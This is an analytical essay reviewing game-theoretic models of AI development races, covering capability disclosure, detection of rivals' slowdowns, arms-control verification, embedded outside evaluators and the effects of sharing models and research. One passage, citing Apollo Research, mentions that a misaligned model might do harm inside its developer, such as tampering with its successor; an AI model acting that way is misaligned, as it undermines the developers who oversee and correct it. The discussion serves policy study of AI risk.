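$$s(x)=\frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x}F(c)^{e}\,dc}{F(x)^{e}},$$

again with a ceiling of 1. Here *F* is the probability distribution of a state's capability after adding luck.

The private-information formula fails a simple test. When *μ* shrinks to zero, both states have the same capability and both know it. Private and public information are then the same thing, so the states should choose the same safety level under both. With *e* = 1, the public conditions give 2/*m*, as does the article's formula for no information. The private formula gives only about 1.39/*m*, which makes privately informed states look more reckless than they would be.

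The error seems to come from treating luck as part of a state's capability, as though each state knew how lucky it would be before choosing its precautions. In the race the article describes, luck comes into play only after the states have chosen their precautions.

The mistake changes the result. At *m* = 6, with the graph's parameters, the formula gives a private risk of about 43%, close to the public risk of about 44%, which is why the curves cross there. Solving numerically for the states' choices from their payoffs instead gives a private risk of about 34%. At *m* = 3, where the published graph shows disclosure to be safer, the same method gives about 12% for private information and 18% for public. Disclosure is therefore more dangerous at both values of *m*.

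These calculations are approximate and cover only one pair of parameters, so they don't rule out a reversal at other values. But they remove the main evidence that luck by itself makes disclosure safer. The exception in the 2013 formulas is better supported. In those formulas, public information is safer if *μ* is less than *e* and *e* is below 1, and a very small amount of luck would not change that. Disclosure can also make a particular race safer by revealing a wide gap, but a regulator who didn't already know the gap could not count on that.

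### When the loser can cause a disaster too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions because real projects often run dangerous tests before anyone wins. In the space race, for example, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded the next month. This version of the model gives the winner's safety level a weight *γ* between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − *γ*.

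The more the loser's safety affects the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the states know. Each state has less reason to be careful, and more of the risk depends on the loser, which is likely to be the weaker state and to take fewer precautions. When information is private and enmity is fairly low, the weakest states become more careful because their safety counts even when they lose. Moderately strong states become the most reckless, and they win more often than the weakest states.

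Luck protects the states much less when the winner and loser matter equally. With *μ* = 1.44, *e* = 0.9, *m* = 5 and no information, the article's formula gives a risk of disaster of about 46% in this case, compared with 1% if only the winner matters. At *m* = 10, the figures are 51% and 11%. Rules for the front-runner alone would therefore leave much of the danger in such a race unaddressed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the problem to air pollution. Citing earlier research, they say that states have cut sulfur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, because a state keeps more of the benefit from cutting sulfur. They also find that a careless rival makes a careful state less careful. If democracies fear disasters more than autocracies do, as they assume, a democracy will take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

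### Missiles, satellites and bombs

To test their ideas, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one historical case for each combination of gap and information:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

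Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race with the United States. In their account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would think they had lost and stop competing. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

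The misjudgment may well have sped up the early build-up, but it can't explain most of what followed. By the article's figures, the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after it had learned the truth. The case also fits the model badly. The Americans wrongly believed that their rival was far ahead, rather than being unsure of its position. In the model, states can't bluff, and a state that knows its rival is far ahead usually competes less.

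Sputnik is the article's example of disclosure starting a race. Each side knew that the other had a satellite program, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The Soviet launch in October 1957 changed his mind, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The launch clearly made the Americans hurry, but the case doesn't show whether they hurried because the two sides were close, as the model requires. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer from the later American launch that the gap was small, but in October 1957 the Americans might just as easily have concluded that they were far behind.

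Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as an example of secrecy preventing a race. It pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. (Their article calls the first one thermonuclear, but South Africa built simpler fission bombs.) They say rivals did not respond with their own programs because they didn't know how advanced South Africa was. But it's hard to see who would have raced South Africa. The United States and the Soviet Union already had far larger arsenals, so the gap with the leaders was large. South Africa also had another reason for secrecy, since discovery could have led to isolation or an attack.

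The remaining case, Argentina and Brazil, has the same difficulty. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that these countries, which could have built nuclear weapons, stayed out of the race because everyone knew how far behind they were. They also say that a state that tried to catch up would risk severe international retaliation. Fear of retaliation could have kept both countries out even if nobody had known the size of the gap.

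Emery-Xu and colleagues say that uncertainty about German progress was one reason the United States put speed ahead of safety in the Manhattan Project, its effort to build an atomic bomb. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. (Their article says he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but it cites a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, and Roosevelt died in 1945.) However, they add in a footnote citing Daniel Ellsberg that the project continued to take unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Better information about Germany might therefore have changed less than Einstein thought.

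They also use the Manhattan Project to show how rising decisiveness affects behavior. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish. Spending reached 0.4% of US GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller still feared that it could ignite the atmosphere, which other physicists had shown was improbable. This history fits the theory, but the United States also entered the war during those years, which could have had the same effect. Also, *m* concerns the belief that whichever side is slightly ahead will finish first, which is different from the belief that a bomb is possible.

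These cases show that governments react to what they believe about a rival, and sometimes react badly. They can't show how often disclosure helps or harms, because the authors chose them to illustrate the model rather than collecting every comparable race. A proper test would also include cases in which close rivals disclosed their capabilities and stayed careful. Most of the evidence is about how fast states moved or how many weapons they built, whereas the model predicts how carefully they worked.

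### How decisive was the AI race in 2026?

If *m* describes the race among frontier AI developers, we might hope to estimate it from how often the lead changes. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of language-model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The news site The Decoder counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks (*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

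This turnover is weaker evidence than it seems that the race involves a lot of luck, because some of it isn't competition between companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro. Other changes are too small to measure reliably. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, but each model's uncertainty range spans more than 11 points. The leader also depends on the index. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

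Even perfect measurements of turnover wouldn't reveal *m*. Two developers with equal performance each have a 50% chance of winning at every value of *m*, so frequent changes in the lead could mean only that the developers are closely matched. Public information also makes closely matched rivals the most reckless. That recklessness is mild if *m* is low, but if *m* is high, a lead of just seven weeks might decide the race if it came at the right moment.

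Topping an index is also different from winning the race in the model, because that race ends as soon as someone wins. A developer that loses first place on an index can release another AI model a month later. The scores also come from AI models that the public or testers can examine, so they are weak evidence about unreleased ones. They measure performance after developers have given up some capability to take precautions, and nobody knows how many index points a developer would lose by being fully safe. Without that number, researchers couldn't convert even a reliable record of leads and upsets into the race model's *m*.

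Developers will act on what they believe about *m*, even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk, and gave the excitement about language models as an example. A laboratory that expects a few weeks' lead to decide the race has a reason to cut testing now, even if luck will matter far more than it thinks.

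## Seeing whether rivals have slowed down

In the 2013 race model and its 2023 successor, each team chooses its precautions only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint. A real race goes on for years. One laboratory can stop, a second can notice and stop too, and the first may be willing to stop only because it expects the second to follow. Being able to see rivals' restraint therefore has effects that disclosing capabilities can't have in a model where teams choose only once.

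In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, finding out sooner whether rivals have slowed down usually makes restraint easier, but in one case it leads two firms to race until disaster strikes when they could have stopped.

### A limit to the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop a technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the leading technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

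Suppose the two firms are level and one of them stops. By going on a little longer, the other raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. The limit of the race, *τ*ᴿ, is the first date at which the gain no longer exceeds the risk:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial t_{\text{own}}}}_{\text{profit growth from going on alone}}\le\underbrace{\lambda}_{\text{disaster rate}}$$

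Neither firm continues past the date *τ*ᴿ if each can see immediately when the other stops. The proof uses backward induction, working back from the last decision. A firm that is alone in the race at *τ*ᴿ stops, because continuing is no longer worth the risk. If both firms are still developing at that date, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this, find itself alone and stop too, which ends the danger. A firm would gain most from continuing if its rival stood still, but even then it wouldn't be worth the risk, so both stop. The same argument works with more firms, since each one that stops can rely on the rest to follow.

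In the coordination problem from *The Manhattan Trap*, mutual racing is an equilibrium because both sides choose at the same time. Perfect visibility removes that equilibrium here, because a firm that stops knows its rival will respond.

The firms may still stop very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. According to the formulas, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 44%. Two rivals can continue until about 3.5, when that chance is 78%.

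### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Detection occurs at rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. Its rival, having heard nothing, can't tell whether the firm is still developing or has already stopped.

If detection is slow enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. Each firm expects the other to continue, and if it stopped alone, its rival would probably not respond in time. Slow detection doesn't make endless racing inevitable, because there are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

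In the paper's main numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α* of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β* of 0.25, the discount rate *r* is 0.1 and the disaster rate *λ* is 1. If we take a year as the unit of time, disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if detection is no faster than

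$$\bar\omega=\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}=\frac{1}{15},$$

which is an average delay of 15 years. This seems absurdly lenient when disaster is due in a year. But mutual restraint is worth so much more than racing that a firm will stop for a one-in-sixteen chance that the news arrives before the disaster. A smaller danger or a more impatient firm would require faster detection.

If detection is faster than this, every equilibrium in the example eventually ends in a stop. But each firm would rather stop second, so both go past *τ*ᴿ while waiting for the other to stop. They go less far past it as detection speeds up, because a firm gains less from continuing after its rival stops if the rival will soon find out.

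### How faster detection can backfire

So far, both firms have been sure that the other would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A firm that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. Trust is the probability *p* that the rival is willing to stop, and the results are stated in terms of the odds, *ℓ* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

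Two firms that are willing to stop can do so together at an agreed time, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one can stop first, and the other can follow when it learns of this.

Stopping together fails if a firm would rather wait for proof. If the rival has stopped, waiting is worth *V*_wait, which is less than the 10 from stopping at once because the firm prolongs the danger. If the rival never stops, waiting is worth 1.18, while stopping at once is worth only 0.74. Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium when

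$$\ell\ge\ell_{\text{low}}=\frac{V_{\text{race}}-V_{\text{alone}}}{V_{\text{both}}-V_{\text{wait}}}.$$

Stopping first is a bolder choice. It is worth *V*_first if the rival is willing to follow and 0.74 if it isn't. This beats racing forever when

$$\ell>\ell_{\text{high}}=\frac{V_{\text{race}}-V_{\text{alone}}}{V_{\text{first}}-V_{\text{race}}},$$

provided that *V*_first exceeds *V*_race. Otherwise no amount of trust is enough. The two thresholds divide trust into three zones, which the last column works out for an average delay of four years:

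| Trust | Condition | Outcome | Probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | *ℓ* below *ℓ*_low | Nobody ever stops | Below 7% |
| Medium | *ℓ* from *ℓ*_low to *ℓ*_high | Willing firms stop at once in one equilibrium, and nobody stops in another | 7% to 30% |
| High | *ℓ* above *ℓ*_high | Two willing firms race forever with probability at most (*ℓ*_high/*ℓ*)² | Above 30% |

The theorem requires each firm to be willing with the same probability, independently of the other. Profits must follow the exponential form *e*^(*α* × own technology − *β* × rival's technology), with *α* > *β* > 0. The disaster rate must be constant and above *α*, *r* must exceed *α* − *β*, and *ω* must be at least *β*. The theorem also assumes that *ℓ*_low is below *ℓ*_high. Otherwise, the medium zone disappears and the low zone ends at *ℓ*_high.

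Faster detection moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first less costly, because a willing rival follows sooner, so *ℓ*_high falls. But it also makes waiting for proof less costly, so *ℓ*_low rises. Here are the payoffs for a firm that gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being willing to stop (odds of 0.09):

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
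|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If it takes four years to detect that a rival has stopped, neither firm gains by waiting for proof, so they can stop together. With a one-year delay, each firm would rather keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, so the only equilibrium is endless racing. With a six-month delay, stopping first is better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh put the two turning points at detection rates of 0.43 and 1.79, or average delays of about 28 months and 7 months. A monitoring program that cut the delay from four years to one would therefore backfire.

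This reversal is real, but with these numbers it can occur only when trust, *p*, is between about 7% and 12%. A firm with more trust than that moves directly from the medium zone to the high zone as detection improves. When *p* is 50%, cutting the delay from four years to six months lowers the maximum chance that two willing firms race forever from 19% to below 1%.

The numbers also break one of the theorem's conditions, because *r* is 0.1 and *α* − *β* is 0.25. Raising *r* to 0.3 satisfies the condition, and the same formulas still give a reversal when *p* is between about 16% and 27%.

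Even when detection takes only six months, at 8.3% trust a firm still does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping at the same time, so one firm has to go first. If the firms can't agree on which, both may hold out. The theorem puts an upper limit of about 90% on the chance of an endless race between two willing firms, and even instant detection lowers that limit only to 30%. An agreement on who stops first would help more here than further improvements in monitoring.

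### Pausing and starting again

Firms can restart a training run, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets them choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. In this second model, Fudenberg and Koh add a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional readiness. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a firm at full speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, so pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold has caught up.

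When the leading firm paces, it moves along the threshold at speed *g*. If the other firm is behind, it develops at full speed until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead.

Suppose there is a constant disaster rate *λ* above the threshold, with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.2. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.1 a year. Both therefore do better by racing when *λ* is below 0.1 and by pacing when it is above 0.1.

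The second cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.2. Consider a firm that leads a rival who always races. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader avoids the disaster rate *λ* for a while, but its own progress adds less to its profits, which costs it 0.2 a year. Above this cutoff, the leader prefers to slow down even though its rival won't. With a discount rate of 0.3, two level firms that start on the safety threshold face these values:

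| Disaster rate | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety. In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profits and gains at most temporary safety. Even with perfect visibility, the firms could end up in either equilibrium, so seeing two laboratories race doesn't show that pacing is impossible for them.

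Even firms willing to pace may not do so if they start too late. In the middle row, two level firms already past the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they race on, because the lost growth and continued danger outweigh the benefit of pausing. The one-year limit comes from setting the paper's formula for the value of waiting equal to the value of racing.

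### Progress behind closed doors

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed capabilities, which are also the only ones that create profits and danger. A firm can therefore break an agreement to pace for *L* before anyone notices, building a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

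The threat of a race holds the agreement together. Both firms pace until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then they race forever. In the example, the longest lag at which this threat works is the solution to

$$\frac{1-x}{\lambda}+\frac{x}{\lambda+0.1}=5,\qquad x=e^{-\lambda L}.$$

The left side is the value of cheating and the right side is the value of pacing. The solution is about 1.1 years at *λ* = 0.12, 3.1 years at *λ* = 0.15 and 7.1 years at *λ* = 0.18. Small disagreements about the danger therefore make a large difference to how much secrecy an agreement can withstand.

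Below a disaster rate of 0.1, the firms can't sustain pacing however transparent they are, because both do better by racing. Above 0.2, they can sustain it at any lag. But the equilibrium test in the model with a lag is weaker, since it only rules out changes of plan that a firm would gain from at the outset, and joint racing also passes it at every lag and disaster rate. If a firm's rival is level with it and certain to race, slowing down alone doesn't make anyone safer, because the rival's racing determines the danger.

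Shorter lags never make pacing harder in this model, but faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop in *Racing to Ruin*. This is probably because a firm that has stopped for good can't punish a rival for waiting to see proof, while a firm that has only slowed down can speed up again. Neither model combines the ability to resume with doubt about whether the rival would ever hold back. Real laboratories can resume and have such doubts, so it is unclear how often faster detection would backfire among them.

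*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems stayed dangerous forever, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing rather than to how high it was. A high but steady risk would then prolong the race, because firms that might lose everything anyway have less to protect.

### The cost of letting someone check

Faster detection usually requires letting outsiders inspect, which creates a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be likely enough to expose cheating without giving the monitoring side too large a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons.

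In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, the first state keeps a deal without inspections if

$$\underbrace{[a+(1-a)d]\,S}_{\text{expected loss of the deal}}\ge\underbrace{aG-k}_{\text{expected gain from cheating}}.$$

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is the most the deal can offer, *G* is the gain from being armed and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *a* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 4, so the deal holds only if *d* is at least one third. If satellites and spies provide a *d* of 0.2, the states need inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where a base is weakest, and the monitoring state may then do better by attacking than by keeping the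 deal. If no level of inspection can deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms contests that account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. Limits on large warships worked better because spies could check them. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory. These cases are important but aren't a representative sample. Still, the pattern of which agreements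 succeeded fits the theory well.

*The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about verifying limits on superintelligence. It borrows Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's rule that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology isn't widely used across the economy. A superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centers, which satellites can see without revealing any new secrets. States could also keep those centers separate from the computers that run their military AI. But the paper concedes that checks would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. It also expects arms control for AI in general to fail, because civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. This is a serious problem for pacing, because companies would have to slow development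 of the same general-purpose models that they sell.

In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make agreements possible. States that expected deception may then accept intensive verification as a calculated risk, while states that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring as a hedge. Even good monitoring can only show what a rival is doing now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean a promise not to threaten other states' survival with AI, and they warn that a state's intentions may change once it becomes dominant.

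### An evaluator inside the laboratory

One way around the problem is to let an outsider see a company's secrets but publish only conclusions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in a company could shorten or eliminate the lag between internal progress and public knowledge of it. Their example is METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI models.

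But an evaluator could easily reveal a laboratory's capabilities as well as its restraint. Suppose it reports that a laboratory has paused training and that its best unreleased model is six months ahead of anything public. News of the pause may persuade a rival to pause too. The news about the model is capability disclosure, which can make a race more reckless if it shows that two laboratories are nearly level. In the second Fudenberg–Koh model, the two kinds of news are inseparable because firms judge each other's speed by watching capabilities. A real evaluator could report more selectively. If it reported only that a laboratory had used no more than an agreed amount of computing power that quarter, rivals would learn little about the laboratory's position. They would learn more from a report that its models were still below an agreed capability level.

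Offers of access quickly followed proposals to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon said they supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. They also cite a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it.

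Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a safety argument for such access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model might already have done harm inside the company, such as by tampering with its successor. Testing that late also reveals little about whether a company is pacing, because outsiders see new capabilities only at the end of the lag. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working to become an embedded evaluator itself.

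Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

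These negotiations already show the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. NDTV cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of information that may be too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival would need this kind of information to judge whether Anthropic had slowed down.

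OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, among them Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He is more enthusiastic about OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so regular figures could help rivals see whether progress had slowed and how far ahead or behind they were.

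METR now has agreements with both companies. With their consent, it could check them against the same standard and announce whether both had complied, without revealing which was ahead. Neither company could do this through its own disclosures. A joint announcement would also remove each company's temptation to wait for proof that the other had stopped before stopping itself. But Anthropic's reported terms cover risks, incidents and safety practices, not the speed of development, and the companies would have to agree on a pace before METR could verify that they were keeping to it.

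## Sharing models, code and research

An evaluator can confirm a laboratory's slowdown without giving its rivals anything to build with. Sharing technology may help rivals catch up, leaving the leader less time for safety. But it may also make a lead less profitable, so that everyone has less reason to race.

### What a developer can share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately:

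| What is open | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but may tighten the race around the arrival of advanced AI |
| Data | Much like source code, though privacy matters and many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | "Unambiguously good", provided they don't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities | Mixed, because society can prepare better but the race may intensify |
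| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and helps projects whose aims many people share |

His verdict on safety techniques assumes that developers don't respond to better methods by taking bigger risks.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them. She also suggests that a developer could publish the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that optimizes for it. Outsiders could then check the system's objective without being able to build the system.

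Developers now often share model weights instead, a case neither author discusses separately. A rival that downloads the weights can use and adapt the finished system immediately, but it doesn't necessarily learn how to train the next one. Sharing weights therefore raises a laggard to a certain level once, while sharing methods can also speed up its later progress.

### When a narrower lead leaves no time for safety

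Bostrom worries mainly about sharing science and source code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they will differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. He also supposes that some safety work can't begin until the rest of the system is nearly finished. In his example, designing and testing a way to control the AI takes six months after everything else works.

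Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of a rival that skips safety work. The leader can spend six months on safety and still finish three months before the rival. If sharing cuts the lead to three months, the same safety work lets the rival finish first. The leader can finish first with a safe AI only if its lead is longer than the delay from safety work, so a short enough lead rules out every safety method that takes time if the leader is to stay ahead. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance, for instance if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

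Sharing can also shorten the delay. Outside researchers may find problems that a developer has missed, and Bostrom thinks they may help more with safety than with capability, because developers get less objective feedback about safety and can more easily fool themselves about it. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone. If their help cut the control work from six months to two, a developer with a three-month lead could again do the work and finish first.

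Research published long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then even if it had been kept private, so early sharing may do little to reduce the leader's advantage. Bostrom considers a policy of sharing at first and stopping later, but notes that it would undermine one benefit of openness. Openness can assure rivals that they will share in the gains even if they lose the race, which gives them less reason to put speed before safety. A developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes can't credibly give that assurance.

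In the 2013 race model with public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. If sharing halves the lead and leaves enmity unchanged, safety falls to 0.25. If it halves enmity as well, safety stays at 0.5. Sharing would therefore have to create substantial goodwill to make up for a large loss of lead.

### When a free alternative reduces the prize

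The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* argues that open models probably don't intensify the race and may make it less intense. Customers who can use a free model will pay for a closed one only to the extent that it is better. A company that expects a free model to overtake its own therefore has less to gain from training a bigger model.

The post models a single company selling closed models to *n* identical customers for *m* days. A model that costs *x* to train is worth *f*(*x*) a day to each customer. If the best open model cost *x* and the company's model cost *y*, a larger amount, the company's revenue is

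$$nm\,[f(y)-f(x)].$$

A better open model reduces this revenue. But if the company already has the model that cost *y* and is deciding whether to train one that costs *z*, upgrading would raise revenue by *nm*[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)]. This gain doesn't depend on the open model, which reduces revenue by the same amount whether or not the company upgrades.

The result changes if an improved open model, which cost *x*′, will overtake the company's current model after *k* days. The gain from upgrading immediately is then

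$$nk\,[f(z)-f(y)]+n(m-k)\,[f(z)-f(x')].$$

This is smaller than before, because *x*′ is greater than *y*. Suppose there are a million customers and 300 days. The current closed model is worth $1.50 a day to each customer, and the upgrade would be worth $2.00:

| Value of the open model per day | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 throughout | $150 million | $300 million | $150 million |
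| $1.30 throughout | $60 million | $210 million | $150 million |
| $1.00, then $1.80 after 100 days | $50 million | $140 million | $90 million |

If the upgrade costs $120 million, the company trains it in the first two cases but not in the third.

The post lists several things that the model omits. The first, that open models may make closed models easier to train, could reverse the result. If the company could use published methods to cut the cost of its upgrade from $120 million to $80 million, the upgrade would be worthwhile even in the third case. Bostrom expects voluntary sharing to speed up research on balance, but he also cites a 2003 model by Saint-Paul in which free innovations can drive out so much commercial research that growth slows.

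A more serious gap is that the post equates racing with training bigger models and ignores how carefully companies develop them. A smaller prize can make a company less careful because it has less to lose. Suppose a company has finished a model, and ten more days of testing would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%. A disaster would end all its sales. If the company's advantage over free models will last 365 days, it can expect 337 days of sales with testing and 329 without, so it tests. If a free model will catch up after 120 days, the company can expect about 105 days of sales with testing and 108 without, so it skips the tests.

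Bostrom's argument and the post also assume different prizes. In the post, the prize is continuing profit, which a free alternative can reduce. In Bostrom's argument, the prize is being first to build an AI powerful enough to shape the future, and no one can download such a system until someone has built it. Which argument applies therefore depends largely on whether the AI race has a finish line, which has long been disputed.

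A company may want both sales and a decisive lead. In the third row of the table, the upgrade falls $30 million short of paying for itself. If the company valued a decisive lead at $10 billion, the upgrade would cover that shortfall by raising its chance of getting one by only 0.3 percentage points. So even a company that thinks a decisive lead is unlikely can have reason to upgrade, despite the effect of free models on its sales. Lost sales could still slow it down, because it needs money to pay for its next model.

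### Sharing in return for restraint

Sharing can also be a reward for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, which they describe as a preliminary draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In each round of the model, a state decides whether to fund research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might lead to transformative AI, which permanently benefits the state that finds it and permanently harms the other.

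Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and they return to competing. The leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, while the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is doing research and it shares only what it has tested.

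The bargain may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard has such a good chance of winning that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to stop sharing. A leader that shares too much could therefore end the bargain by narrowing the gap from two to one.

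The high stakes of transformative AI make this bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per round, the same as the cost of a round of research, the leader won't share, however large or small its lead. It no longer fears losing enough to share in exchange for restraint. Bargains also fail if ordinary discoveries are too valuable, because each side then gains too much by breaking them.

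When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up without any bargain. Sharing technology can then bring it back into the race. Suppose it does research only when it is fewer than three discoveries behind. If it is three behind and someone gives it one discovery with no conditions, the gap narrows to two and it resumes research.

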